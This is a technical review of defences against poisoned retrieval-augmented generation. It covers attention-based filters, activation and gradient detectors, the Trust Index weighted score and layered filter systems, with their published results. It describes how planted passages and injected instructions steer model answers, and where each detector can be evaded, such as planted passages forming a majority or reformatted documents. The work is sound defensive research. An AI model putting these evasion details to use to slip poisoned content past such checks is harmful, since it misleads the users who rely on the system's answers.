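Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, a model computes attention weights, which set how much it draws on each earlier token. It computes many sets of these weights in parallel, and Choudhary and colleagues average them into one table $A$. The entry $A[i,j]$ is the average attention weight from token $i$ of the answer to token $j$ of the prompt.

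The score of a passage $z_t$ is the attention that its $\alpha$ most-attended tokens receive from the whole answer. Dividing by the total for all $k$ passages gives the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS), here as a percentage:

$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t)=\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\in\mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)}A[i,j],\qquad \mathrm{NPAS}(z_t)=100\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{k}\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_s)}.$$

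With ten passages, an equal share is 10%. Choudhary and colleagues tried $\alpha=5$, $\alpha=10$ and a version that counts every token. Counting only the top few tokens keeps a passage from scoring high just because it is long.

One test question asks how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. The planted passage gives 3 instead of 5. When Llama 2 repeated the false answer, its attention was concentrated on a few tokens in that passage, such as "3" and "6". Some of these tokens each received more attention than many entire unpoisoned passages.

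### Removing the passages that stand out

The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) removes passages with unusually high scores. The operator first sets a variance threshold and the largest share of passages, $\epsilon$, that an attacker might control. The filter then works as follows:

1. The model answers from all the passages, and the filter sorts them by NPAS. Models pay slightly more attention to text near the end of a prompt, and sorting reduces this effect.
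2. The model answers again from the sorted passages, and the filter computes the variance of the new scores.
3. If the variance is at or below the threshold, the filter keeps all the remaining passages. Otherwise it removes the one with the highest score.
4. The filter repeats steps 2 and 3 on the remaining passages until the variance is low enough or it has removed the share $\epsilon$.

The table shows an invented example with ten passages, two of them planted, and $\epsilon=0.2$. The threshold is 26.2, the value Choudhary and colleagues used.

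| Round | Planted passage A | Planted passage B | Each honest passage | Variance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 20% | 7% | 36.8 | remove A |
| 2 | – | 28% | 9% | 35.7 | remove B |
| End | – | – | 12.5% | 0 | keep the rest |

The threshold is one standard deviation above the mean variance of clean sets, measured using Llama 2 and news questions from RealtimeQA. With ten passages, a single passage exceeds the threshold once it receives about 25% of the attention, or two and a half times an equal share, if the other nine split the rest equally. With five passages, the same threshold would correspond to about 30%, only one and a half times an equal share. An operator who changes the number of passages should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

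The tests covered five models, including Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and used 100 questions from each of four question sets. In the main tests, the attacker planted one passage among ten and the filter could remove at most one, so the filter's limit matched the number of planted passages. On RealtimeQA with Llama 2, injected instructions succeeded on 88% of questions without the filter and on 2% to 5% with it. With GPT-4o on the same questions, false passages like those of the 2024 attack succeeded on 27% without the filter and on 9% to 11% with it.

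Among attacks that had succeeded against the undefended system, the filter removed the planted passage 86% of the time on average. It also removed a legitimate passage from an average of 24% of clean sets (range 9% to 36%). Losing one legitimate passage in ten rarely changes the answer, and Choudhary and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 4% to 6%.

### A game that defines stealth

Cryptographers often define security through a game between an attacker and a defender, and Choudhary and colleagues do the same for stealth. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves its top-k passages from the clean corpus. The attacker, who knows the whole system, adds at most $\lfloor\epsilon k\rfloor$ planted passages, and the arbiter retrieves again. The defender receives the two sets in random order and has to pick the poisoned one. The defender's advantage is

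$$\mathrm{Adv}=\left|\Pr[\text{defender wins}]-\tfrac12\right|,$$

which is 0 for guessing and 0.5 for a defender who is always right. An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no defender with a reasonable amount of computing time (formally, polynomial time) has an advantage above $\tau$. A single successful defender therefore proves that an attack is not stealthy, but a single failed one does not prove that it is.

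Their own defender picks the set with the higher NPAS variance. Counting only attacks that had worked on the undefended system, it won 78% of the games on average, an advantage of 0.28. The rate ranged from 41%, worse than guessing, to 99%, depending on the model, the question set, the attack and $\alpha$.

The game is easier than real detection because the defender can compare the poisoned set with a clean set for the same question. A deployed filter has only one set and must compare its variance with a fixed threshold, even though the variance of clean sets differs between questions. The 78% is therefore probably higher than the ROC-AUC would be.

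The length of the planted passages also seems to have helped the defender. The false passages were about twice as long as the honest ones because the researchers repeated the text to simulate a strong attacker. On average across the published rates, the defender won 82% of games against these passages when it counted every token, but 67% when it counted only the top five. The injected instructions were about as long as the honest passages or shorter, and the top-five version did better against them, winning 86% of games compared with 81%. Some of the extra attention on the false passages may come from their length or repetition.

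### Attention spread across documents

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measure the same concentration with entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when a few documents receive most of it. They divide each document's attention by its length and convert the results into shares $w_k$ that add up to 1. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{k}w_k\ln w_k.$$

When five documents receive equal shares of attention, the entropy $H$ is 1.61. If two planted documents receive 40% each and the other three split the rest equally, $H$ falls to 1.27. The D-SCAN detector is a linear classifier trained on entropy and other attention measures.

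In the tests, PoisonedRAG texts replaced two of the five retrieved documents. With ten answers per question, D-SCAN reached a ROC-AUC of 0.83 on HotpotQA, 0.91 on MuSiQue and 0.93 on 2Wiki, three sets of questions that require several documents. With one answer, it reached 0.80, 0.88 and 0.87. Asking a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to detect the poisoning gave 0.79, 0.85 and 0.85, so most of D-SCAN's lead came from the repeated answers.

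D-SCAN also detected planted documents when the model did not give the attacker's answer, which a detector that examines only the answer could not do. Ren and colleagues also found that poisoned documents made the model more confident and its repeated answers more alike. A system that treats low confidence as a warning sign would therefore tend to rate poisoned answers as more reliable.

### Classifying activations: RevPRAG

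In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) train a detector on examples to recognize the model's internal state when it is about to give a poisoned answer. The detector uses activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, recorded at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. This method does not assume that poisoning concentrates attention.

A separate neural network turns these activations into an embedding. Its training uses three examples at a time: an anchor $x_a$, an example $x_p$ with the same label and an example $x_n$ with the other label. The loss is

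$$L=\max\big(d(x_a,x_p)-d(x_a,x_n)+m,\;0\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero once the example with the other label is farther from the anchor than the matching one by at least the margin $m$. To judge a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of, by default, 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on five models, from GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion, using Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. It detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers, with false-positive rates of 0.1% to 7.0%. Results were similar for two other ways of writing the planted text and for open-ended questions, such as how to make a relationship last.

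The labels make this task easier than the one an operator faces. A "correct" example pairs accurate documents with a correct answer, and a "poisoned" one pairs planted documents with the attacker's answer. This leaves out cases where the model reads a planted document but still answers correctly, or misreads accurate documents. The labels also don't show whether the classifier has learned to detect that the model was misled or to recognize the style of the planted texts. Including accurate passages written by a language model in the same style would help separate these explanations.

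When Ren and colleagues reran RevPRAG on HotpotQA, it reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.71. The error rates that Tan and colleagues originally reported for Llama 3 8B on that dataset correspond to about 0.98 for a detector that only gives a yes or no. The rerun included failed attacks, which RevPRAG was not trained to detect, and Ren and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Still, a gap this large is reason not to expect the original error rates on a new system.

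### Tracing the answer's tokens: TRACE

TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, needs no training and runs before the model answers. It looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved documents. The influence of a token with embedding $x_i$ is

$$I(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\rVert_2,$$

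which measures how much a small change in the token's embedding would change the probability that the model continues with the text $y$.

In the first phase, $y$ is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. In the balanced setting, it keeps only phrases that appear in at least four documents. If five planted documents name Tim Cook as head of OpenAI, TRACE should keep "Tim Cook".

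The second phase uses "Tim Cook" as $y$ and finds the three most influential tokens in each document. TRACE raises an alarm if a token from the phrase, such as "Cook", is among those three in at least three documents. The alarm also shows the operator which answer the attacker probably wanted, information that most other detectors do not provide.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six models with four to eight billion parameters, using the three question sets and default attack of the 2024 study. In the balanced setting, it caught 88% of poisoned sets and flagged 13% of clean ones, averaged over three of the models. Requiring the token to appear in four documents in the second phase cut the false-positive rate to about 8%. With looser settings, TRACE caught over 90% of poisoned sets for nearly all the models.

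Retrieving more documents creates more accidental repetition. With the thresholds unchanged, the false-positive rate rose to 58% with ten documents and 85% with twenty. The average time per question also rose, from under 4 seconds with five documents to 50 seconds with twenty. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first screen that sends suspicious cases to another check, because most alarms will be false when attacks are rare.

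### The honest document that holds the answer

Suppose a user asks who runs OpenAI, and only one of ten retrieved passages names anyone. The model has to take the name from that passage, whether it comes from an honest article naming Mira Murati or a planted one naming Tim Cook. If that passage receives 28% of the attention and the other nine receive 8% each, the variance is 36, and the AV Filter would remove the passage whether it was honest or planted.

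This is a serious problem for Choudhary and colleagues' starting argument. They compare a planted passage with the other passages in its set, but the relevant comparison is with an honest passage that supplies the answer. Shen and colleagues found that such passages are often scarce in search results.

Choudhary and colleagues show that, averaged over many questions, honest passages at each position in the prompt receive nearly equal attention. But the averages would also be nearly equal if one passage dominated every question, as long as its position varied. Their false-positive rates are better evidence, because attention was uneven enough to trigger the filter in about a quarter of clean sets. They acknowledge this problem and assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer. They do not claim that attention shows which passage caused an answer. Removing a passage and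 having the model answer again tests that more directly.

D-SCAN's tests use questions that require facts from several documents. This favours the method, because the model should spread its attention more widely when the documents are clean. When a single document is enough to answer the question, attention over clean sets would probably be more concentrated, making them look more like poisoned ones.

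TRACE can mistake honest documents for planted ones because honest documents often agree. Five accurate articles that all name Sam Altman can trigger the same alarm as five planted ones that name Tim Cook. Chen and colleagues collected 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, and ran them through three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of the runs. In four out of five of those alarms, the phrase it reported as suspicious matched the correct answer.

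A detector needs evidence besides influence to distinguish an honest influential passage from a planted one, starting with the content of the other retrieved passages. If they give a different answer, the influential passage deserves a closer look, although it may just be more recent. If they do not address the question, its influence is no reason for suspicion. The risk score in Cordon-MAS treats these two cases alike because it multiplies influence by lack of support. Multiplying influence by contradiction instead would avoid penalizing a passage just for being the only source.

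A trusted source, or a record of who added the document and when, can settle cases that the retrieved documents alone cannot. Each passage's influence on the answer indicates which one to check first. An operator could then check only the claim that appears to have decided the answer, instead of paying a fact-checker to examine every claim in ten documents.

### When planted passages fill the context

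The AV Filter can miss planted passages once they are the majority, because none of them has to stand out. If six of ten passages are planted and receive 14% of the attention each, while the four honest ones receive 4% each, the variance is 24, which is below the threshold, so the filter keeps all ten. If all ten are planted and share attention equally, the variance is 0, lower than in almost any real clean set. The filter weakens even before planted passages are the majority. With four among ten, the 2024 attack still succeeded on about a third of the multiple-choice questions.

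TRACE works best in this situation. The table compares TRACE's results in its balanced setting, averaged over three models and three question sets, with RevPRAG's results for Mistral-7B on HotpotQA.

| Planted documents among five | Caught by TRACE | Caught by RevPRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 23% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 97.7% |

With looser thresholds, TRACE flagged 68% of the sets that contained one planted document. But it identified the attacker's answer in only 8% of them, so some other repeated word triggered most of those alarms.

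RevPRAG's results for five planted documents need an explanation, because the retrieved set then contains no unpoisoned text for comparison. The detector could be drawing on the model's memory of the true answer or on the labelled examples of earlier attacks. If it depends on memory, it may flag accurate news, as a belief check does. It may also miss a new style of planted text if it depends on the examples. Tan and colleagues suggest retraining the detector as new attacks appear.

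### Why closed models are a problem

The AV Filter and D-SCAN need attention weights, RevPRAG needs activations, and TRACE needs gradients, which require the model's weights. A customer who uses a closed model through an API normally gets none of these. The provider has them all and could run such a detector, as Tan and colleagues suggest, but the customer would then have to rely on the provider's threshold and error rates.

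The other option is to measure a different model. Choudhary and colleagues computed the attention scores with Mistral-7B and passed the filtered passages to GPT-4o. The plain-language summary of *Through the Stealth Lens* presents this as a way to protect closed models. On RealtimeQA, the filtering cut the success rate of injected instructions from 33% to between 5% and 7%. It also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions from 70% to about 62% when there was no attack.

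This works only to the extent that both models react to the same passages. The filter may miss a planted passage that changes GPT-4o's answer but not Mistral-7B's, and it may needlessly remove an honest passage that dominates only Mistral-7B's answer. The reactions could match less closely for the models companies use now. The largest model whose internals these four studies examined had 13 billion parameters, and newer models may weigh conflicting documents differently.

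## The Trust Index: a weighted sum with a penalty

Every signal misses some kind of bad document. A list of suspicious phrases misses a false statement that contains none of them, and a false statement passes a faithfulness check if the answer repeats it. Many detectors therefore combine several signals into one trust score. The Trust Index of Giri and colleagues is a useful example because its formula is short and the published figures show what each part contributes.

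### Three inputs and five signs of poison

The Trust Index has three inputs, each between 0 and 1. Factuality, $F$, is the degree to which the retrieved documents entail the system's answer. Consistency, $C$, is the degree to which the documents agree with each other. The poison probability, $P$, comes from a detector that looks for five signs in each document:

- phrases that override instructions or announce a contradiction
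- odd formatting, such as too many capital letters or suspicious repetition
- a contradiction between the document's two halves
- a contradiction with another retrieved document
- an embedding far from the average of the retrieved set

Contradictions between documents can therefore lower the score twice, once through $C$ and once through $P$. The sign of the last term is doubtful, because the distances published for GuardRAG suggest that planted documents are often closer to the average than legitimate ones.

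The detector turns these signs into a probability $P_i$ for each document, though the paper gives no formula for this step. It then averages over the $k$ retrieved documents, giving more weight to those that are more similar to the question:

$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_iP_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity of document $i$ to the question. Suppose five documents have similarities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.30, 0.20 and three times 0.17. If the top document has a poison probability of 0.90 and the others 0.10, $P$ is 0.34. If the suspicious document is in last place instead, $P$ is 0.23. The weighting is meant to keep a barely relevant document from deciding the verdict on the whole set.

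### The weighted sum

The Trust Index is

$$T=0.40\,F+0.35\,C+0.25\,(1-P).$$

The system flags a result when $T$ is below 0.5. It also reports one of four trust levels, from high to very low. It lowers $T$ when the best-matching document has a similarity below 0.30, because the search may have found nothing relevant.

$F$ needs the finished answer, so the full score is not available before generation. An operator who wants to stop a poisoned document from reaching the model has only $C$ and $P$. Giri and colleagues allow for using these two alone, but the threshold of 0.5 would no longer make sense, because without $F$ the sum cannot exceed 0.60. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 gives

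$$T_{\text{before}}=0.58\,C+0.42\,(1-P),$$

which is a different detector and would need its own threshold and its own test. The published results for the Trust Index use all three inputs, so they describe a check on a finished answer.

The same documents can also get different scores because the score depends on the answer. As with any faithfulness check, $F$ rises when the model repeats a planted claim. Raising $F$ from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 0.28 to the score, which is more than $P$ can subtract.

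### Why a high poison probability can still pass

Giri and colleagues describe a case in which the model ignores a poisoned passage and answers from the legitimate ones. Factuality and consistency stay high even though the poison detector is nearly certain. With $F=0.8$, $C=0.7$ and $P=0.9$,

$$T=0.40\times0.8+0.35\times0.7+0.25\times0.1=0.59,$$

and the result passes.

In any weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange between the components (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011, *Ratings and rankings*). In the Trust Index, a rise of 0.10 in factuality cancels a rise of 0.16 in the poison probability $P$, whether $P$ goes from 0.10 to 0.26 or from 0.80 to 0.96. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for building indices of national wellbeing, calls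 such a score fully compensatory, because a surplus in one component can make up for any deficit in another at a fixed rate. That may be acceptable when the components are amounts of the same good, but it is harder to defend when one of them is evidence of an attack. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) rejects the plain weighted average for security scores on these grounds.

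### The penalty and its limit

Giri and colleagues' remedy is to multiply $T$ by a penalty, which they call a dampener, once $P$ exceeds 0.70:

$$d(P)=\begin{cases}1 & P\le 0.70\\[2pt] 1-0.4\,\dfrac{P-0.70}{0.30} & P>0.70\end{cases}\qquad T_{\text{final}}=T\cdot d(P).$$

At $P=0.9$ the multiplier is 0.733, so the score in the example falls from 0.59 to 0.43 and the system flags it. The multiplier falls steadily from 1 to 0.6, so a tiny change in $P$ never makes the score jump.

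But the penalty is mild. If factuality and consistency are both perfect, $T$ equals $1-0.25P$, and the final score drops below 0.5 only when $P$ exceeds about 0.96. The table shows how high $F$ and $C$ must be for a result to pass when the two are equal.

| Poison probability | Multiplier | Result passes if $F$ and $C$ are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
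| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.96 | 0.65 | no value is high enough |

A successful attack tends to produce high values of both $F$ and $C$. In the 2024 attack, nearly all the retrieved documents are planted, so $F$ and $C$ may both be close to 1, and detection would then depend on $P$. But such documents would probably show none of the five signs, so there is little reason to expect $P$ to reach 0.96.

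A stricter design caps the total. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) grades AI agents with a weighted sum of ten scores from 0 to 100. If the score for security, faithfulness to tool output or keeping to the expected course of action is 29.9 or lower, the total cannot exceed 30. A similar rule for the Trust Index could cap $T$ at 0.30 whenever $P$ exceeds 0.70, which would flag every such result. However, a cap can make the total drop suddenly. In AgentAudit, an otherwise perfect agent falls from 94 to 30 when its security score slips from 30 to 29.9. A cap also means that one unreliable component can cause good material to be rejected.

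### Whether one document can trigger the penalty

Because the published formula averages poison probabilities, it also means that a lone planted document should almost never set off the penalty. In the example with five documents, one document with a poison probability of 0.90 raised $P$ to 0.34 at most. To bring $P$ to 0.70 while the other four stay at 0.10, that document would need three quarters of the total weight, so its similarity to the question would have to be three times that of the other four combined. Retrieved documents rarely differ that much in similarity.

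The reported figures do not fit a weighted average. For questions whose source document contained an injected instruction, the average $P$ was about 0.99. A weighted average can be that high only if nearly every retrieved document scores close to 0.99, but just 30% of the documents in the corpus were poisoned. Using the highest score instead would explain the 0.99, but it would also have caused many false alarms, and that run had only one. If poisoned documents are spread at random, about three quarters of the clean questions would have at least one among their neighbours. The tested program probably combined the scores in a way the formula leaves out, so anyone who builds the detector from the paper should check how $P$ behaves before relying on the penalty.

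At the other extreme, swapped names and numbers produced an average $P$ of about 0.32, far below the point where the penalty starts. At that level, the system flags a result only if $F$ and $C$ are both weak. If they are equal, both must be below 0.44.

### What merging gained and lost

Giri and colleagues tested the parts of the index separately on 100 TruthfulQA samples, using Llama 3.3 70B and a mixture of attacks. They stored the three inputs for each sample, then recomputed the verdict without some of them, keeping the threshold at 0.5. Fifteen samples were poisoned and 85 were clean, so the published percentages can be converted to whole numbers of samples.

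| Version | Poisoned samples caught (of 15) | False alarms (of 85) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality alone | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Factuality and consistency | 2 | 3 | 13.3% | 40% | 20.0 |
| Poison detector alone | 8 | 2 | 53.3% | 80% | 64.0 |
| Weighted sum without penalty | 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 100% | 23.5 |
| Weighted sum with penalty | 6 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 57.1 |

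F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Here it ranges from 0 to 100.

The poison detector alone had the best F1. Adding factuality and consistency raised precision by removing the detector's two false alarms, but lowered recall by missing two poisoned samples it had caught. Accuracy was 91% either way, compared with 85% for a system that accepts every sample. A hospital would probably accept two false alarms to catch two more poisoned documents.

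Without the penalty, the weighted sum catches only two poisoned samples. The penalty, which depends on $P$ alone, accounts for the other four detections. Giri and colleagues write that the penalty raised recall from 0%, but in their table recall without the penalty is 13.3%, and 0% is the recall for factuality alone.

The comparison is also weaker evidence for merging than it looks, because every version uses the same threshold of 0.5. Using the poison detector alone with a higher threshold on $P$ might have removed the same two false alarms. Checking this with the stored scores would take minutes, but the published ablation does not include it.

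All these differences are tiny in absolute terms. Giri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 19.8% to 64.3% for the full index's recall, which includes the poison detector's 53.3%. The index's 100% precision means that all six of its alarms were correct. It raised no false alarms on 85 clean samples, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%.

### The hand-chosen weights

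Giri and colleagues chose the weights by hand. They gave factuality the most weight because they consider it the most precise signal, and the poison detector the least because they consider it prone to false alarms. In their ablation, however, factuality alone raised one alarm, which was false, while eight of the poison detector's ten alarms were correct.

A component's influence on the total also depends on how it correlates with the other components, not only on its weight. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. All three scores vary equally, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Considered alone, teaching and administration each account for 66% of the variation in the total, while publications account for 23%. These shares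 overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) likewise finds that components which correlate with others contribute more than their stated weights suggest.

Contradictions between documents probably affect the Trust Index more than either weight suggests, because they change both $C$ and $P$. Factuality may affect it less than its weight of 0.40 suggests, because it cannot separate good documents from bad ones when it defaults to 0.5.

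Giri and colleagues tested whether the exact weights matter by changing each one by up to 0.10 in either direction and rescaling the three to add up to 1. Across 125 combinations, accuracy stayed between 90% and 91%, F1 between 54.5 and 57.1, and precision between 85.7% and 100%. With 15 poisoned and 85 clean samples, these ranges are possible only if every combination caught six poisoned samples and raised at most one false alarm.

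This is a real finding because the weights changed considerably, with factuality's ranging from about 0.27 to 0.56 after rescaling. But the test reused the scores of the same 100 samples, so it cannot show how the weights would perform on new documents. All 125 combinations also kept the penalty and the threshold fixed. Since four of the six detections depend on the penalty, its starting point of 0.70 and its strength probably matter more than the weights.

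Results for other weighted scores show how much a test of only nearby weights can miss. In *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning*, Yu, Niu and He (2026) built a trust score for deciding which of a vision model's numerical estimates, such as an object's speed, to keep. They chose the weights by hand, fixed them before the test, and compared them with several alternatives. The table gives the average accuracy of the kept answers when the system keeps half.

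| Method | Accuracy of the kept answers |
|---|---|
| Hand-chosen weights | 0.489 |
| Random changes to those weights (average) | 0.488 |
| Equal weights | 0.444 |
| Weights learned from a validation set | 0.412 |
| Agreement between repeated answers only | 0.499 |

Small random changes to the weights made almost no difference, but equal weights did clearly worse. The small effect of minor changes therefore doesn't show that the choice of weights is unimportant. A single signal did best in this comparison, as in Giri and colleagues' ablation.

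The choice of weights can also matter greatly. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) searches an AI agent's stored memory for poisoned entries. It scores each entry by combining its influence on a harmful output, with weight $\alpha$, and its inconsistency with other entries, with weight $1-\alpha$, then deletes the most suspicious entries. With GPT-4o answering questions, the attack succeeded 70% of the time before the clean-up. Afterwards it succeeded 34% of the time with $\alpha=0.4$, never with $\alpha=0.6$ and 29% of the time with $\alpha=0.8$. The default, 0.6, was the best of the four values tried on the tasks used for the main results. Because the optimum is so narrow, an operator with different data could easily choose a weight that works much less well.

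The weights could instead be learned from examples, but that needs more data than 15 poisoned samples. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) tried this on three combined detectors of AI-written text. The learned weights gave no consistent advantage over weights found by a simple search, and they sometimes overfitted the validation set. Preset weights are common in poison detection. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), for instance, adds up its signals with default weights between 0.2 and 1.0. It gives its highest risk rating to items at or above the 99th percentile. This avoids a fixed threshold, but about one item in a hundred gets that rating even in a clean corpus.

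Giri and colleagues leave optimizing the weights, penalty and threshold together to future work. The threshold may be the most urgent, since its best value differed across the three language models they tested.

### Running time

The evaluation adds about 14.7 seconds per sample on a CPU, which makes the system roughly 17 times slower than plain RAG. Most of this time goes to 20 NLI runs. That number matches the design, which compares each of the five documents with the answer (five runs), the two halves of each document with each other (five runs), and every pair of documents (ten runs).

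The computation grows faster than linearly with the number of documents, contrary to what Giri and colleagues state, because the method compares documents in pairs. By the same count, ten documents would need 65 runs and twenty would need 230, which would take about 48 seconds and nearly three minutes at the same speed. Three documents need only nine runs, and in the tests they gave the same accuracy, precision and recall as five.

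Giri and colleagues expect a GPU to bring the evaluation below two seconds, but they have not tested this. For now they recommend the index for work that can wait, such as screening a knowledge base in batches or checking retrieved advice during code review, with a person reviewing whatever it flags. In a chat system, 15 of the 20 comparisons could run while the model generates its answer, and only the five that involve the answer have to wait until it is complete.

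## Other ways to combine signals

Suppose someone breaks into a reputable news agency's website and posts the item that names Tim Cook as head of OpenAI. The source is good, the text is fluent, and nothing in it looks like an instruction to a model, but other documents contradict it. The Trust Index would add up these signals. Three other common designs handle the conflict between them differently.

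| Design | What happens when signals disagree |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Reassuring signals offset a warning at a fixed rate |
| Filters in series | One filter's rejection removes the document |
| Learned classifier | The verdict follows the labels of similar cases in the training data |
| Updated probability | Each signal shifts the odds by as much as it distinguishes planted from clean documents |

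### A weighted sum that includes the source

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, score each retrieved document $d$ by

$$\text{trust}(d)=0.45\,\text{provenance}+0.35\,\text{consistency}+0.20\,\text{relevance}$$

and drop it if the total is below 0.35. Provenance depends on the document's source: 1.0 for a trusted source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one marked as poisoned. Consistency is the share of the document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents. Relevance is the retriever's similarity score, which gets the smallest weight because attackers write their texts to raise it.

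A document from a trusted source scores at least 0.45, even if its consistency and relevance are both zero. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the filter never drops a correctly labelled clean document, but it also means that the filter keeps the planted item on the news agency's website.

A bad label does much less to exclude a document. Consistency measures shared vocabulary, so a contradiction hardly lowers it. "Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI" and "Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI" share six of their eight words, so their consistency is 0.75. The table assumes a relevance of 0.80.

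| Source label | Points from provenance | Total score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.45 | 0.87 | kept |
| Unknown | 0.23 | 0.65 | kept |
| Marked as poisoned | 0.05 | 0.47 | kept |

Even a document marked as poisoned passes the cutoff, but the label still affects its ranking. Three language models later vote on the answer, and if they disagree, the system uses the ranking to discard the lowest-scoring third of the documents and searches again. The complete system blocked nearly all standard attacks but gave no protection once the attacker changed the documents' formatting.

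### Filters in series

Letting each signal reject a document on its own prevents good signals from offsetting bad ones. TriShieldRAG does this when it screens documents before adding them to the corpus. It sets a document's suspicion score to the highest of several warning scores instead of their sum. A word-for-word copy of the target question is therefore enough to keep a document out of the corpus, even if the document is a legitimate help page.

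Filters in series work in much the same way, but each one receives only the documents the previous one let through. Suppose three filters each catch 80% of planted documents and wrongly remove 10% of clean ones. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of planted documents and 73% of clean ones pass all three. If all three filters miss the same planted documents, 20% of the planted documents get through.

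TRIS, the system by Bin Munir and colleagues that includes a belief check, retrieves 50 documents and has up to three layers:

1. The first layer computes new embeddings with a different model from the retriever's, sorts the documents into three clusters and keeps the largest. If no cluster is clearly the largest, it keeps everything.
2. The second layer compares the first 20 tokens of each document with the question. It removes the document if the overlap in words or short phrases exceeds 0.8.
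3. The third layer is the belief check, which removes documents that strongly contradict what the language model remembers.

By default, the third layer runs only when the first two disagree. The table shows the attack success rate on Natural Questions for each combination, with GPT-3.5-turbo writing the answers. In the first kind of attack, the planted text opens with the question. In the second, the attacker knows the retriever and optimizes the opening against it.

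| Layers in use | Opens with the question | Optimized opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| 1 | 33% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | about 71% |
| 3 | 68% | about 71% |
| 1 and 2 | 3% | 53% |
| 1 and 3 | 11% | 28% |
| 2 and 3 | 3% | 68% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9% | 28% |

On Natural Questions, the first two layers cut the success rate of the simpler attack from 67% to 3% and raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 74%, close to the 76% without an attack. The second layer alone cut attack success to 4%, so the first layer added little on this dataset. TrustRAG did about as well, with an attack success rate of 2% and the same accuracy. The two layers also cut attack success from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO.

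Adding the third layer raised attack success from 3% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the increase to the belief check removing clean passages. With fewer clean passages, any surviving planted text makes up a larger share of the model's input.

The third layer is useful when the attacker paraphrases the question instead of copying it. In a test of this attack, the retriever still returned 4.97 of the five planted documents on average, and the second layer removed almost nothing. The attack succeeded on 45% of Natural Questions without a defence, 32% with the first two layers and 15% with all three. The third layer raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. But it added 16 to 19 seconds per question, while the first two layers and generating the answer together took about 0.35 seconds.

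In the same test, the first layer distinguished poorly between planted and clean documents. It removed about 17 of the 50 documents per question, including about half of the planted ones and a third of the clean ones. Its separate embedding model was meant to provide an independent view of the documents, but attack success did not change significantly when Bin Munir and colleagues replaced that model with the retriever's own.

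Running the third layer only when the first two disagree saves time, since it would run for just 21% of questions on HotpotQA. But a planted document that passes the first two layers causes no disagreement, so the third may never check it. An operator who expects paraphrased attacks should therefore run the third layer on every question, as Bin Munir and colleagues recommend.

TRIS also needs more documents than many systems retrieve. Attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time with only five documents, because clustering so few is unreliable, but 3% to 4% of the time with ten or more.

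### Learned classifiers

A classifier can learn from labelled examples how to combine the signals. Its inputs, called features, can include a document's length, its similarity to the question and its effect on the answer. Unlike a weighted sum, a classifier can learn that two features are suspicious only together. For example, it can flag short documents that closely match the question for checking, without flagging every short document or every close match.

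In *RAGuard* (not Cheng and colleagues' detector of the same name), Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) tested how much such combinations matter. Their features measure the effect of removing a given document, including how much the model's answer changes and whether the model becomes more certain. They trained two classifiers on these features, a logistic regression (a weighted sum with learned weights) and a neural network.

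The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.377 for logistic regression and 0.732 for the neural network. At least on these features, a weighted sum misses much of the available information, even with learned weights.

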